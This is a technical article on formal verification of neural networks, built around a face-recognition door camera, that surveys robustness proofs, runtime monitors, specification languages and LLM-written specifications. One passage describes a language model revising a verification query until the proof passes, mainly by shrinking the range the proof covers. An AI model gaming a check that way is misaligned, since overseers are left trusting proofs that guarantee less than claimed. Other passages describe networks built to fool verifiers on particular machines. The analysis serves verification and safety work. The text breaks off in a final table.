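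If a camera fails a joint check, the supplier can train the network on combined changes. In the experiment by Hsiung and colleagues, this raised accuracy under the three-part attack from 19.1% to 32.5% but lowered it on unchanged pictures from 87.0% to 82.1%. *SpaceDG* (2026) used degraded images to train a model that answers questions about spatial relations in pictures, and the model's average accuracy on six realistic mixtures of damage rose from 37.0% to 62.4%. Training on single changes may help only slightly with combined ones. *CLEAR* (2026) trained its model on pictures with one kind of damage each, and on pictures with three kinds the model scored 65.8 on average, compared with 63.2 for the baseline model, Bagel.

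The supplier may have no photographs that show two changes together, such as a failed lamp and a misted lens. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests learning a generator for each change and feeding the output of one into the other. Training on such combinations made traffic-sign classifiers almost 25% more robust than the baseline methods did. An engineer could place the same kind of chain in front of the door camera's network and try to verify that the network is robust to both changes together, though errors in the first generator would affect the second.

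### What joint checks cost

When a verifier splits each parameter's range into pieces, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, combined rotation of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1% on handwritten digits. Splitting each of these three ranges into four pieces takes 4³ = 64 queries per picture, and splitting each into ten takes 1,000. These ranges are much smaller than the changes at a staff entrance.

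Dividing each of five parameters into ten pieces gives 100,000 queries per photograph. Even at one second per query, checking 1,000 photographs would take one processor more than three years. VeeP reduces the number of queries by adapting the size of the pieces, but it cannot combine more than two kinds of change.

Pixel noise adds one parameter for every pixel value, but verifiers bound these parameters without splitting each range, so the extra computation can be moderate. In the Airbus study, proofs took an average of 84 seconds for brightness of 0.5, 315 seconds for noise of 0.05 and 760 seconds for both together. These averages exclude queries that timed out.

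Reusing parts of earlier proofs saves less time than one might hope. Das and colleagues store a set of neuron values, taken from the middle of the network, for which the rest of the proof is known to succeed. If the values for a new query lie inside this set, the verifier can stop there. In tests where a few pixels could change freely, their tool was on average only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of this kind. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the stored sets hardly ever applied.

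If a joint proof is impractical, a company can at least test combinations. *TestifAI* (2026), by the same team as *TESTNAV*, predicts the effect of three or more changes from tests with one or two. For four changes with six levels each, this takes 171 tests instead of 1,296. The prediction can be wrong if three changes interact in a way that doesn't show up in tests of pairs, so the paper recommends adding some three-change tests if an engineer suspects this.

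### When separate checks are enough

Separate proofs are sufficient if the changes never occur together. This may be true of glare from direct sun and noise in night-time pictures. It is a domain assumption, so the site manager should confirm it, ideally with photographs. An overlap can be easy to miss, as when low sun and a lit lamp shine on the same face at dusk.

Separate checks are unnecessary once the joint property has a proof, because the joint set contains both single sets. It still makes sense to run them first, because they are usually faster and a counterexample to one component also refutes the joint property. In the Airbus study, the property failed for 139 pictures with brightness of 0.5 alone, so those pictures needed no joint query at that brightness.

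Two changes of the same kind can be merged into one. If evening light is 0.49 of normal and a dirty lens lets through 0.70 of it, the camera receives 0.49 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34 of the normal light. The company needs a single exposure component that reaches k = 0.34.

For an embedding network, separate bounds can sometimes be added. Suppose a change in exposure moves Anna's embedding by at most 0.15 and noise moves it by at most 0.05. The total is at most 0.20, but only if the noise bound holds around every picture that the exposure change can produce. A noise bound proved only around the normal photograph does not cover the darkened one, where noise may move the embedding further. If the network has a guaranteed Lipschitz constant, its noise bound holds around all pictures, so the two bounds can be added.

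In most other cases the company needs joint properties, but not necessarily one that covers every change at full strength. The site manager's list of operating conditions shows which changes occur together. By day, k might run from 1 to 1.84 with noise up to 0.026. In the evening, k might run from 0.49 to 1 with noise up to 0.10 and a warmer colour from the lamp. A single property for the whole year would combine the strongest sun with the strongest noise, so the network might fail it on pictures the camera never takes. The ranges for neighbouring conditions should overlap, because at dusk the light may still be close to normal when the lamp comes on.

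## What no component covers

Suppose a verifier has proved every component, single and joint, for every photograph in the sample. The company's requirement is about whether the door opens for employees, but these proofs cover only the function that turns a cropped face into an embedding. Anna can still be locked out by the software that runs before the network, by light that leaves nothing to recognise, by the sequence of decisions over several seconds, or by rounding in the deployed program.

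### Cropping, exposure and compression

The engineer simulated each change in light on a finished 112 × 112 crop. At the door, the light changes before the software finds, aligns and crops the face. If X is the whole video frame and A stands for detection, alignment and cropping, the proofs cover g(A(X), p), but the network receives A(g(X, p)).

For a change in exposure, the two pictures are nearly identical as long as A selects the same region. Resizing takes weighted averages of pixel values, and multiplying the values by a common factor gives the same result before or after averaging, apart from clipping and rounding. But aligners typically choose the region from five points on the face, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. If the aligner places one eye two pixels lower in dim light, it tilts the whole crop. The values along the hairline then change as much as if Anna had tilted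 her head, so no exposure set contains the resulting picture.

*Face Shape-Guided Deep Feature Alignment for Face Recognition Robust to Face Misalignment* (2022) found that earlier methods were less accurate with randomly misaligned crops than with no face detection at all. The choice between standard aligners may matter less. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) ran the same face files through eight detection and alignment methods, and the results depended on whether a method scaled faces to a common size, not on which scaling method it used. Those files were photographs altered to defeat recognition, so the results are only indirect evidence about light.

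The camera may also fail to capture a face at all. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* explains that the capture software has to recognise a face before it takes a picture. In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security tested 40 combinations of four capture systems and ten matching systems on 575 volunteers, according to MeriTalk. Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching* reports that the testers attributed 97% of the errors to the camera, and that capture problems had more to do with conditions like lighting than with resolution. If errors at the door followed the same pattern, proofs about the matching network would address only about 3% of them. However, the volunteers walked through in groups, which is harder for a camera to capture than one employee facing it.

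Automatic exposure can push a face out of the verified range even when the light on the face stays the same. Suppose the camera adjusts its exposure to keep the average brightness of the image constant, Anna's face fills a quarter of the frame, and the street behind her is as bright as her face. If the sun comes out and makes the street four times as bright, the average light reaching the camera rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 times its old level. The camera reduces the exposure by that factor, so the face has k = 1/3.25 ≈ 0.31, below the verified limit of 0.49.

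Video compression discards faint detail and adds small ripples near sharp edges, such as the rims of glasses. A joint property for exposure and noise covers these effects if no pixel changes by more than the noise radius, which an engineer can check by comparing frames before and after compression.

For exposure alone, the company can check the whole chain as it would for a uniform shift, by running every possible frame. If the camera stores 256 levels, a range of k from 0.49 to 1.84 gives fewer than 20,000 different frames. At 50 frames per second, running them all through the detector, the aligner, the compression and the network takes less than seven minutes per photograph.

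### Light that leaves nothing to recognise

If the light dims enough, every photograph becomes the same black image. A specification that still requires a match would then require the system to match that image to every employee, and anyone could open the door by covering the lens.

A darkening picture loses facial detail well before it turns black. In the earlier example for the darkest skin, a facial feature differs from the surrounding skin by 0.022, which is between five and six levels in normal light. At about a 45th of normal light, the difference falls below one level, and rounding can erase it. Glare also erases detail, by turning skin pure white.

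The right decision for such pictures is to refuse, which calls for a separate property:

for every x′ with all values between 0 and 0.02, and every employee j: ‖f(x′) − e_j‖ ≥ τ

This set does not depend on any photograph, so the company needs only one query per stored embedding. A second property can cover pictures whose pixel values are all between 0.98 and 1. A closed-list classifier cannot satisfy either property because its output is always someone on the list.

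Neither the property that requires a match nor the one that requires a refusal applies to pictures that are darker than the darkest picture that must match but brighter than the nearly black ones that the system must refuse. The different-person property can cover these pictures because its range is wider. A dim picture of Ben may then fail to match Ben, but it cannot open the door as Anna.

If the software refuses, Anna is still left outside unless it switches on a lamp and tries again. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) suggests commercial iris scanners, which also tell the person where to stand, as a model. A badge reader could serve as a last resort.

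### Aircraft that follow correct advice into each other

When the door software retries, it makes a sequence of decisions, and a proof about single decisions does not establish how the sequence ends. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system under development that advises unmanned aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Its original lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so its developers tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

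*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks with one of the first practical verifiers. One property, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, held for all 42 networks tested. Of the 171 checks across all ten properties, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a timeout. All but one of the counterexamples concerned a single property, and the behaviour they showed turned out to be acceptable.

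Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft that follow the advice actually avoid each other. They made favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, immediate turns, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than about 150 metres apart:

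1. Divide all near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the cases in which the networks would have given the advice that leads to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no cases remain, or until the aircraft are more than 18.5 kilometres apart, where the system is not yet active. The second outcome is a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.
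5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the system turned it back toward that path. The property about aircraft directly ahead does not rule this out, because it requires a turn but does not require the turn to start early enough, go the right way or last long enough.

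Bak and Tran also proved that a restricted version of the system is safe when the aircraft flies at 305 to 366 metres per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and applies to the system with rounded inputs, so it carries over to a real aircraft only if the aircraft rounds its inputs in the same way. At 294 metres per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. Such cases were rare in simulation. In 1.5 million random encounters, an average of 17 ended in a near-collision at constant altitude, and an average of 0.07 did when the altitude difference was shrinking.

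A door can fail in a similar way. Suppose the software switches a lamp on when a picture is too dark and off when a picture is too bright. If evening pictures are too dark without the lamp and too bright with it, the lamp goes on and off indefinitely, and Anna never gets in even though the software correctly refuses each picture.

Repetition can also help an intruder. At ten frames per second, a stranger who waits for a minute gets 600 attempts. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be about 6%. Consecutive frames are similar, so the real figure is probably lower unless the stranger keeps moving.

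### Exact proofs and rounded programs

Many verifiers ignore rounding, which they can do here because the door camera's query uses the word "real". In single precision, however, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. Since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 does give 1, the result depends on the order of the operations, which may differ between processors.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a robustness proof. They adjusted a photograph's brightness until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then searched the pixel ball around it for a picture that the network classified with almost no margin. Tiny random changes to that picture let rounding errors reverse the network's decision. Different software for running the same network made different rounding errors, so each version needed its own search.

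Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much rounding error matters in practice, using the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. For ordinarily trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, his search refuted no certificate for any test image. He then modified a digit network to produce huge internal values that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. On a modified CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% were false. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the margin it requires, and it rejected every certificate that his search had refuted.

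Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that such bounds are not enough if the order of operations can vary. They built networks that detect the precision or order of operations on a particular machine and misbehave only on that machine. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks.

For a company that trusts its supplier, rounding is probably the smallest of the four problems, since a rounding error can only matter where the margin is almost zero. Rounding is a greater concern for a company that accepts a network from an unknown source. Both companies should check that the camera runs the network the verifier analysed. If a supplier converts the weights to 8-bit numbers to use a cheaper chip, the result is a different network, which needs its own proofs.

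### Checking assumptions at run time

The requirement follows from the proofs only if the assumptions about the door are true, and software can check some of these assumptions on every picture. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, proposed such checks for an Audi network that reads a road picture and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

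Like Xie and colleagues with their specification network, the team trained a small extra network to recognise the bend, in this case from neurons close to the output. They recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values over the training pictures, for example −0.1 and 0.6, and in some cases also the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. A verifier then analysed only the remaining layers, for all neuron values within the recorded ranges. On the road, a monitor raises a warning if a new picture produces any value outside these ranges.

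If there is no warning, the proof applies to that picture, however light, cropping or compression changed it. The monitor therefore checks each picture instead of relying on an assumption about all future ones. For the door, the extra network could detect faces that are too dark, and the verifier could try to prove that none of them matches an employee.

The guarantee has several limits:

- The extra network can make mistakes. If a share γ of all pictures show a right-hand bend that it misses, the proof leaves them out, and the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.
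- The proof may fail even within the recorded ranges. Cheng and colleagues could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself is to blame.
- The neurons may lack the necessary information. An extra network that was supposed to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than a coin toss.
- A normal picture can still lead to a wrong decision that the proof does not rule out. A stranger who resembles Anna may produce neuron values well within the ranges.

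A company can also monitor the light directly. If the engineer paints a grey patch on each side of the door within the camera's view, the software can calculate k for every frame from the patches' stored values and detect light from one side by comparing them. But the patches show only the light on the wall, so the software can miss a shadow that a cap casts on Anna's face. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states more generally that software cannot directly monitor every verified property, and that a monitor can work only as well as it translates physical states into data.

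False alarms are the main practical drawback of runtime monitoring. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the intended limits. The second compares brightness, colour saturation and two other image statistics with those of the training pictures. The third checks the network's internal values, much as Cheng and colleagues do, but without a proof. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test pictures. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors but also rejected 39% of the pictures the network had handled correctly.

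The team then altered the brightness of the pictures. All figures are percentages of all pictures:

| Brightness change | Network wrong | Errors caught by image statistics | Correct results rejected by image statistics | Errors caught by internal values | Correct results rejected by internal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Small | 28.1 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
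| Medium | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Large | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |

At the largest change, the monitor of image statistics caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. The monitor of internal values rejected far fewer correct results but missed about two thirds of the errors. Without a proof, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the result is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too often for safety-critical use. More rejections are acceptable at a door than in an aircraft, since Anna can try again or use her badge, but employees would soon complain about a camera that rejects four good pictures in ten.

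For controllers, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves part of the proof to run time. A monitor calculates which states the system could reach next, and a verifier checks whether the safety certificate holds in those states, so a fail-safe can start before the system leaves the proven region. This is not yet practical for face recognition at a door, because a verifier such as VeeP needs about half an hour per image and Anna expects an answer in two seconds.

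### From perception to the whole system

Other recent work tries to prove the whole system safe, including the camera. Verifiers cannot analyse a real camera and its surroundings, so researchers replace both with a model that generates the picture for each situation. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that produces only one picture per situation, so it cannot represent a change in light.

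Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, added inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with its own range. Their example is a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle, using 32 × 32-pixel colour images from a simulator. They divided the starting distances, up to 60 metres, and speeds, up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. In 550 hours on a graphics processor, they proved 4,677 cells safe for every allowed condition, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which they had not yet analysed. By a rough calculation, even full braking could not stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states, which accounts for most of the failures.

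This proof covers a sequence of decisions under changing light, which no set of components for single pictures does. But it applies only to the model that replaces the camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the model's generated pictures resemble simulated ones, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) attach a probability to this missing connection. They estimate from recordings how often the perception network makes each kind of error, and express each rate as an interval. A model checker then calculates the highest chance of failure, β, over all rates within the intervals. For a new environment, they collect new recordings and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates also lie within the intervals. They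 can then say with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. A company could calculate β from summer recordings and use a week of pictures from December to check whether that figure still applies. So far, they have tested the method only on a synthetic task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

Models of this kind can be too optimistic if they average over different conditions. Suppose the door camera recognises Anna in 90% of attempts. If attempts were independent, three in a row would all fail only 0.1% of the time. But if the camera always works on nine evenings out of ten and never on the tenth, three attempts on the same evening would all fail 10% of the time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) avoids this by building a separate perception model for each environmental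 condition. The door camera could likewise have a separate success rate for each condition on the site manager's list: an overcast day, low sun, the lamp at night and a failed lamp.

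## Specifications written with specification languages and language models

An engineer who writes the door camera's queries by hand has to convert every limit into the numbers the network receives, and a verifier can't detect a wrong conversion. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem as the "embedding gap". The user thinks in ordinary units, but the network takes normalised inputs, and the query doesn't record how to convert between them. Entering 0.031 on a standardised scale is an example of a wrong conversion.

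Specification languages narrow the gap by including the conversion in the specification. Language models could save more work by writing the specification from a sentence, but someone would then have to check that it has the same meaning as the sentence.

### Drug doses in clinical units

Vehicle is a language for specifying what a neural network should do. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network that prescribes vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much of the drug damages the kidneys, and too little leaves the infection untreated. Every 12 hours, the network proposes a dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

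The specification gives the ranges in units a doctor would use, such as 36.5 to 40 °C and 50 to 100 kg. The team had standardised the inputs for training, so the specification includes that calculation, reading the means and standard deviations from files, and nobody has to convert the ranges by hand.

The main property concerns a single dose:

c + peak(f(c)) ≤ C_safe

Here c is the current concentration, f(c) is the proposed dose, and peak is the highest concentration that this dose alone would cause. Vehicle sends the property to the verifier Marabou and exports it to Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team used Rocq to prove that if every dose meets this condition, the concentration stays within the limit however many doses follow. When the next dose is due, the effect of earlier doses has passed its peak and can only fall, so the concentration cannot exceed its current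 value plus the new dose's peak. The ACAS Xu properties covered single decisions and had no such link to the behaviour of the whole system.

For the door camera, the darkening half of the exposure component could be sketched in Vehicle's notation as follows, using a closed-list network with three employees.

```
@dataset
photo : Tensor Real [37632]
@dataset
mean : Tensor Real [37632]
@dataset
deviation : Tensor Real [37632]

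@network
doorcam : Tensor Real [37632] -> Tensor Real [3]

darker : Real -> Tensor Real [37632]
darker g = foreach i . (g * (photo ! i) - mean ! i) / (deviation ! i)

@property
exposure : Bool
exposure = forall g . 0.72 <= g <= 1 =>
  (doorcam (darker g)) ! 0 > (doorcam (darker g)) ! 1 and
  (doorcam (darker g)) ! 0 > (doorcam (darker g)) ! 2
```

A colleague can read and criticise this much more easily than 75,264 lines of bounds. The standardisation is visible, and the pixel values run from 0 to 1. But Vehicle's properties have to be linear, so the engineer must calculate the lower limit, 0.49^(1/2.2) ≈ 0.723, separately and round it down. Sirman and colleagues did the same with the exponential functions in their model. Vehicle does not check numbers calculated separately in this way.

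### Errors that a specification language leaves in place

Vancomycert's specification defines one type for raw patient data and another for normalised data, but Vehicle treats them as interchangeable because both are lists of five real numbers. The published text gives the raw ranges the type for normalised data. This does no harm because the calculation is right, but the same mistake could hide a missing conversion.

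The verifier, Marabou, cannot handle strict inequalities, so it cannot search for a concentration strictly above C_safe. Sirman and colleagues report that Vehicle's automatic workaround was unsound, so they required the concentration to stay strictly below C_safe. That is impossible if the concentration is already at the limit, so for the top 1% of the range they added a separate property that requires a dose small enough to count as zero. Rocq then accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation would invalidate the whole proof.

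In the theorem as the paper states it, the total concentration includes only the doses that the network has prescribed. It omits any drug already in the blood at the start, although the starting concentration may be anything up to the limit. The same argument would probably cover this drug too, since its concentration only falls. The safety specification also has no lower limit, so a network that always prescribes a trace of vancomycin would pass. The model of the body assumes that patients swallow the drug, but hospitals normally give vancomycin by drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. No specification language can check this domain assumption.

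### What the extra layers cost

CAISAR, the platform by Alberti and colleagues, translates one specification for use with nine verification tools. It turns arithmetic in the specification into extra network layers, which automates the method that Mohapatra and colleagues used for lighting changes. It can also apply a property to every row of a dataset, so an engineer is less likely to verify only one photograph when they meant to verify a sample.

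The team tested the method on ten ACAS Xu properties. The first concerns a distant, slow intruder, and in ordinary units it starts with a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet. Earlier query files contained only the normalised equivalents of such numbers. The team compared the results for both versions:

| Verifier | Normalised numbers | Ordinary units |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 6 proofs, 4 timeouts | 2 proofs, 8 timeouts |
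| nnenum | 8 proofs, 2 counterexamples | 6 proofs, 1 counterexample, 3 crashes |
| Marabou, Python version | 6 proofs, 2 counterexamples, 2 timeouts | 4 counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

PyRAT gave no contradictory results, but the extra layers made it too slow to prove four properties that it had proved before. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that it had proved in normalised form, and Alberti and colleagues consider these counterexamples false. Running the original network on a reported counterexample reveals such an error, but a false proof would be much harder to notice. The more readable specification is still preferable if the engineer treats the program that translates it as another possible source of mistakes.

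### From a sentence to a query

With both languages, someone still has to write the specification. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, let the user start from a sentence, for example that a bird classifier should be right even if the bird's beak is covered. Their system then works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the object (the beak) and the operation (covering it).
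2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds the beak in the photograph and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box. If the user rejects it, the system stops and returns "unknown".
4. A generator writes a query that requires the network's answer to stay the same for all permitted changes inside the box.
5. An ordinary verifier settles the query.

The team tried this on photographs of 200 bird species and on a table of bank customers, and judged the results by hand. The language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, identified the right object in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt. They found the right region in only 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the configuration. At least one configuration found the right region in 83% of cases, but the user would have to pick the right box from several.

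The generated query also differs from the sentence in that it requires only an unchanged answer rather than a correct one. The bird classifier is right on 74.6% of pictures, so the query requires it to repeat a mistake on about a quarter of them.

The sentence doesn't determine how large the change may be. The prompt limits the language model to exactly one of nine operations: remove, add noise, increase or decrease brightness, increase or decrease contrast, rotate, scale up or scale down. The answer has a field for the object and a field for the operation, but none for a number, so epsilon has to come from a default in the generator or from an engineer. Numbers the user supplies can also be lost. One of the paper's motivating sentences is about loan applicants younger than 50, but the published prompt for bank data has the model return only the attribute and "increase", "decrease" or "change",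 which leaves no field for the 50.

### The face sentence in the pipeline

If the company enters "The camera should recognise faces under lighting variations", the language model will probably output "faces", because it has to name an object and lighting is not an object in the image. The detector then draws a box around the face. Since the face fills most of a 112 × 112 crop, finding the region adds almost nothing here, although it is the main thing the system adds for beaks.

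The language model must also choose a single operation. If it chooses "decrease brightness", the query omits every brighter picture, and the user may not notice because the approval step covers only the box. A query that requires the same output would be far too strict for an embedding network, since any change in light moves the embedding slightly.

Entering Ma's three components separately helps a little, because "darkened" and "brightened" each match one of the nine operations. Normal lighting matches none of them. The engineer still has to choose the formula for the change, its range and the condition on the output.

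The system could be more useful for local changes. Given "Anna should match even if her left cheek is in shadow", it might find the cheek and darken only that region, which none of the one-parameter lighting formulas can do. The shadow would be a crude rectangle with sharp edges, but Elboher and colleagues plan to replace the boxes with exact outlines.

A system of this kind should also reject requirements that it can't express. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a step in a system for robots that work with people. A language model first filters out requirements that the formal model can't represent, and it classified 88.7% of requirements correctly. In the translation step, 95.8% of the formal queries had correct syntax, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. The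 team tested each step on correct input from the step before, so these figures don't include the errors that would accumulate if the steps ran in sequence.

### Test images from a requirement

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) generates test images from requirements and does not attempt a proof. Each requirement uses terms from a fixed glossary and has the form "if the precondition holds, then the network shall meet the postcondition". For example, if a person wears eyeglasses and has black hair, then the network shall report eyeglasses.

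The team uses existing labels, or a model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures, to determine which glossary terms apply to each training picture. It then fine-tunes the image generator Flux on the pictures that satisfy the precondition. Fine-tuning takes a little over an hour per face requirement on one graphics processor. The fine-tuned generator produces 1,000 new pictures, and a program checks the network's output on each one.

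For 19 requirements on handwritten digits, faces and driving, separately trained classifiers judged that 91.9% of the generated pictures satisfied the precondition. The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19. Mozumder and colleagues put false positives below 11.5%, but as a share of all test pictures, not of failures. One requirement was that a car should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead. The team inspected 30 failures of this requirement, and all 30 pictures showed a vehicle within 10 metres. After they retrained the generator on better-chosen pictures, only one of 1,000 pictures failed, and it also violated the precondition. The tests therefore give evidence of real faults for at most 16 requirements.

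In another failure, the network did not slow down for some red lights far down the road, which exposed a weakness in the requirement. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that a developer might add a distance to it. A proof attempt could reveal the same problem, but only if someone had first defined "controlled by a red light" in pixels.

A test suite can't prove that no failure exists. It can only be used to estimate the failure rate on the kind of pictures the generator produces, so if the generator never produces a hard shadow, the tests provide no information about hard shadows. Mozumder and colleagues leave measuring how well the pictures cover a precondition to future work. However, the pictures vary in person, pose and background, while a local proof covers versions of a single photograph. Someone still has to decide how strong a change must be to match a description. For digits, the team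 defined "very thick" by dividing measured thicknesses into ranges, and "dimly lit" would similarly need a limit for k.

The method suits the door camera's face detector better than its matching network. If the network fails to match a generated image of Anna in side light, the reason may be that the image no longer looks like Anna. For the requirement "if the light comes from one side, the detector shall find a face", the image only has to show a realistic face. Testing the detector this way would also check a part of the system that none of the proofs about embeddings cover.

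### When a wrong program passes

A specification can be valid, readable and proved and still not express what its author intended. Two studies from October 2026 measured how often this happens and how well software can detect it. They concern specifications of programs and mathematical statements, so their figures do not apply directly to neural networks.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Three language models received the task description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal specification. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. For an incorrect program, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. If the proof succeeds, the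 specification is either too weak to exclude the error or misled, meaning that it describes what the program does instead of what it should do.

The team sorted the specifications by checking them against up to 40 test cases each. These are the results for the 903 incorrect programs:

| Specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof fails, but the specification is wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
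| Misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Only about a quarter of the programs received a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7%), Frama-C proved an incorrect program correct, and 111 of these specifications were misled. The sorting of specifications agreed only moderately with human judgement, and many of GPT-5.5's unclear specifications may be faithful but too complex for the test. The models ran without their reasoning mode, so current systems can probably do better.

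Wang and colleagues then split the task into two stages and let the models revise their specifications using feedback from Frama-C. The share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs rose from 25% to 29%. For GPT-5.5, however, adding the revisions to the two stages reduced the number of faithful specifications from 256 to 251. The researchers suspect that revision can make a specification match the faulty program more closely.

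A language model that writes specifications for the door camera could go wrong in a similar way. It can't work out the network's behaviour from the weights, but it does get the verifier's result. If its task is to revise the query until the proof succeeds, the easiest revision is usually to reduce epsilon, which narrows the range of light the proof covers, so the company should not let the model change that range.

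### Translating the specification back

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect unfaithful specifications. One language model translates the formal text into plain English without seeing the requirement. A second model, the judge, compares this translation with the requirement without seeing the formal text. The two steps are separate because knowing the requirement can bias the translation. For example, a model that knows the task is to sort a list may overlook that the formal text only requires the output to be in order, which a program can satisfy by always returning an empty list.

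The team tested the method on 3,234 pairs, each containing a requirement and either a program contract written in Dafny or a theorem statement written in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. In 1,380 pairs, someone had altered one side so that the two no longer matched. Another 1,029 pairs contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so that a judge could not score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the percentage of matching pairs accepted and the percentage of mismatched pairs rejected.

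| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The method missed more mismatches when the translating model was also given the requirement, as the team had expected. Giving the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The advantage over a single model may not last, though. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 with one simple prompt. With Gemini as the judge, a version of claimcheck that also gave the judge the formal text scored within a point of the single prompt with the list.

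On Dafny, claimcheck scored 93.1, rejecting 94.5% of the mismatched pairs and accepting 91.7% of the matching ones. If 10 of 200 specifications were wrong, it would flag about 9 of them along with about 16 correct ones, so an engineer would still have to read about 25 specifications to find the 9 wrong ones.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether the formal text or the English is wrong. Vancomycert's specification treats two cases differently, depending on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. The formal text handles both correctly, but the paper's English explanation swaps them. A back-translation could reveal the disagreement, but an engineer who then changed the formal text to match the English would introduce an error.

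### A back-translation of the three face components

Here is how a back-translation check would probably deal with several mistakes in Ma's split into normal, darkened and brightened faces:

| Mistake | Back-translation | Would the comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The "darkened" component uses the full pixel ball | Each value may rise or fall by up to 0.1 | Yes |
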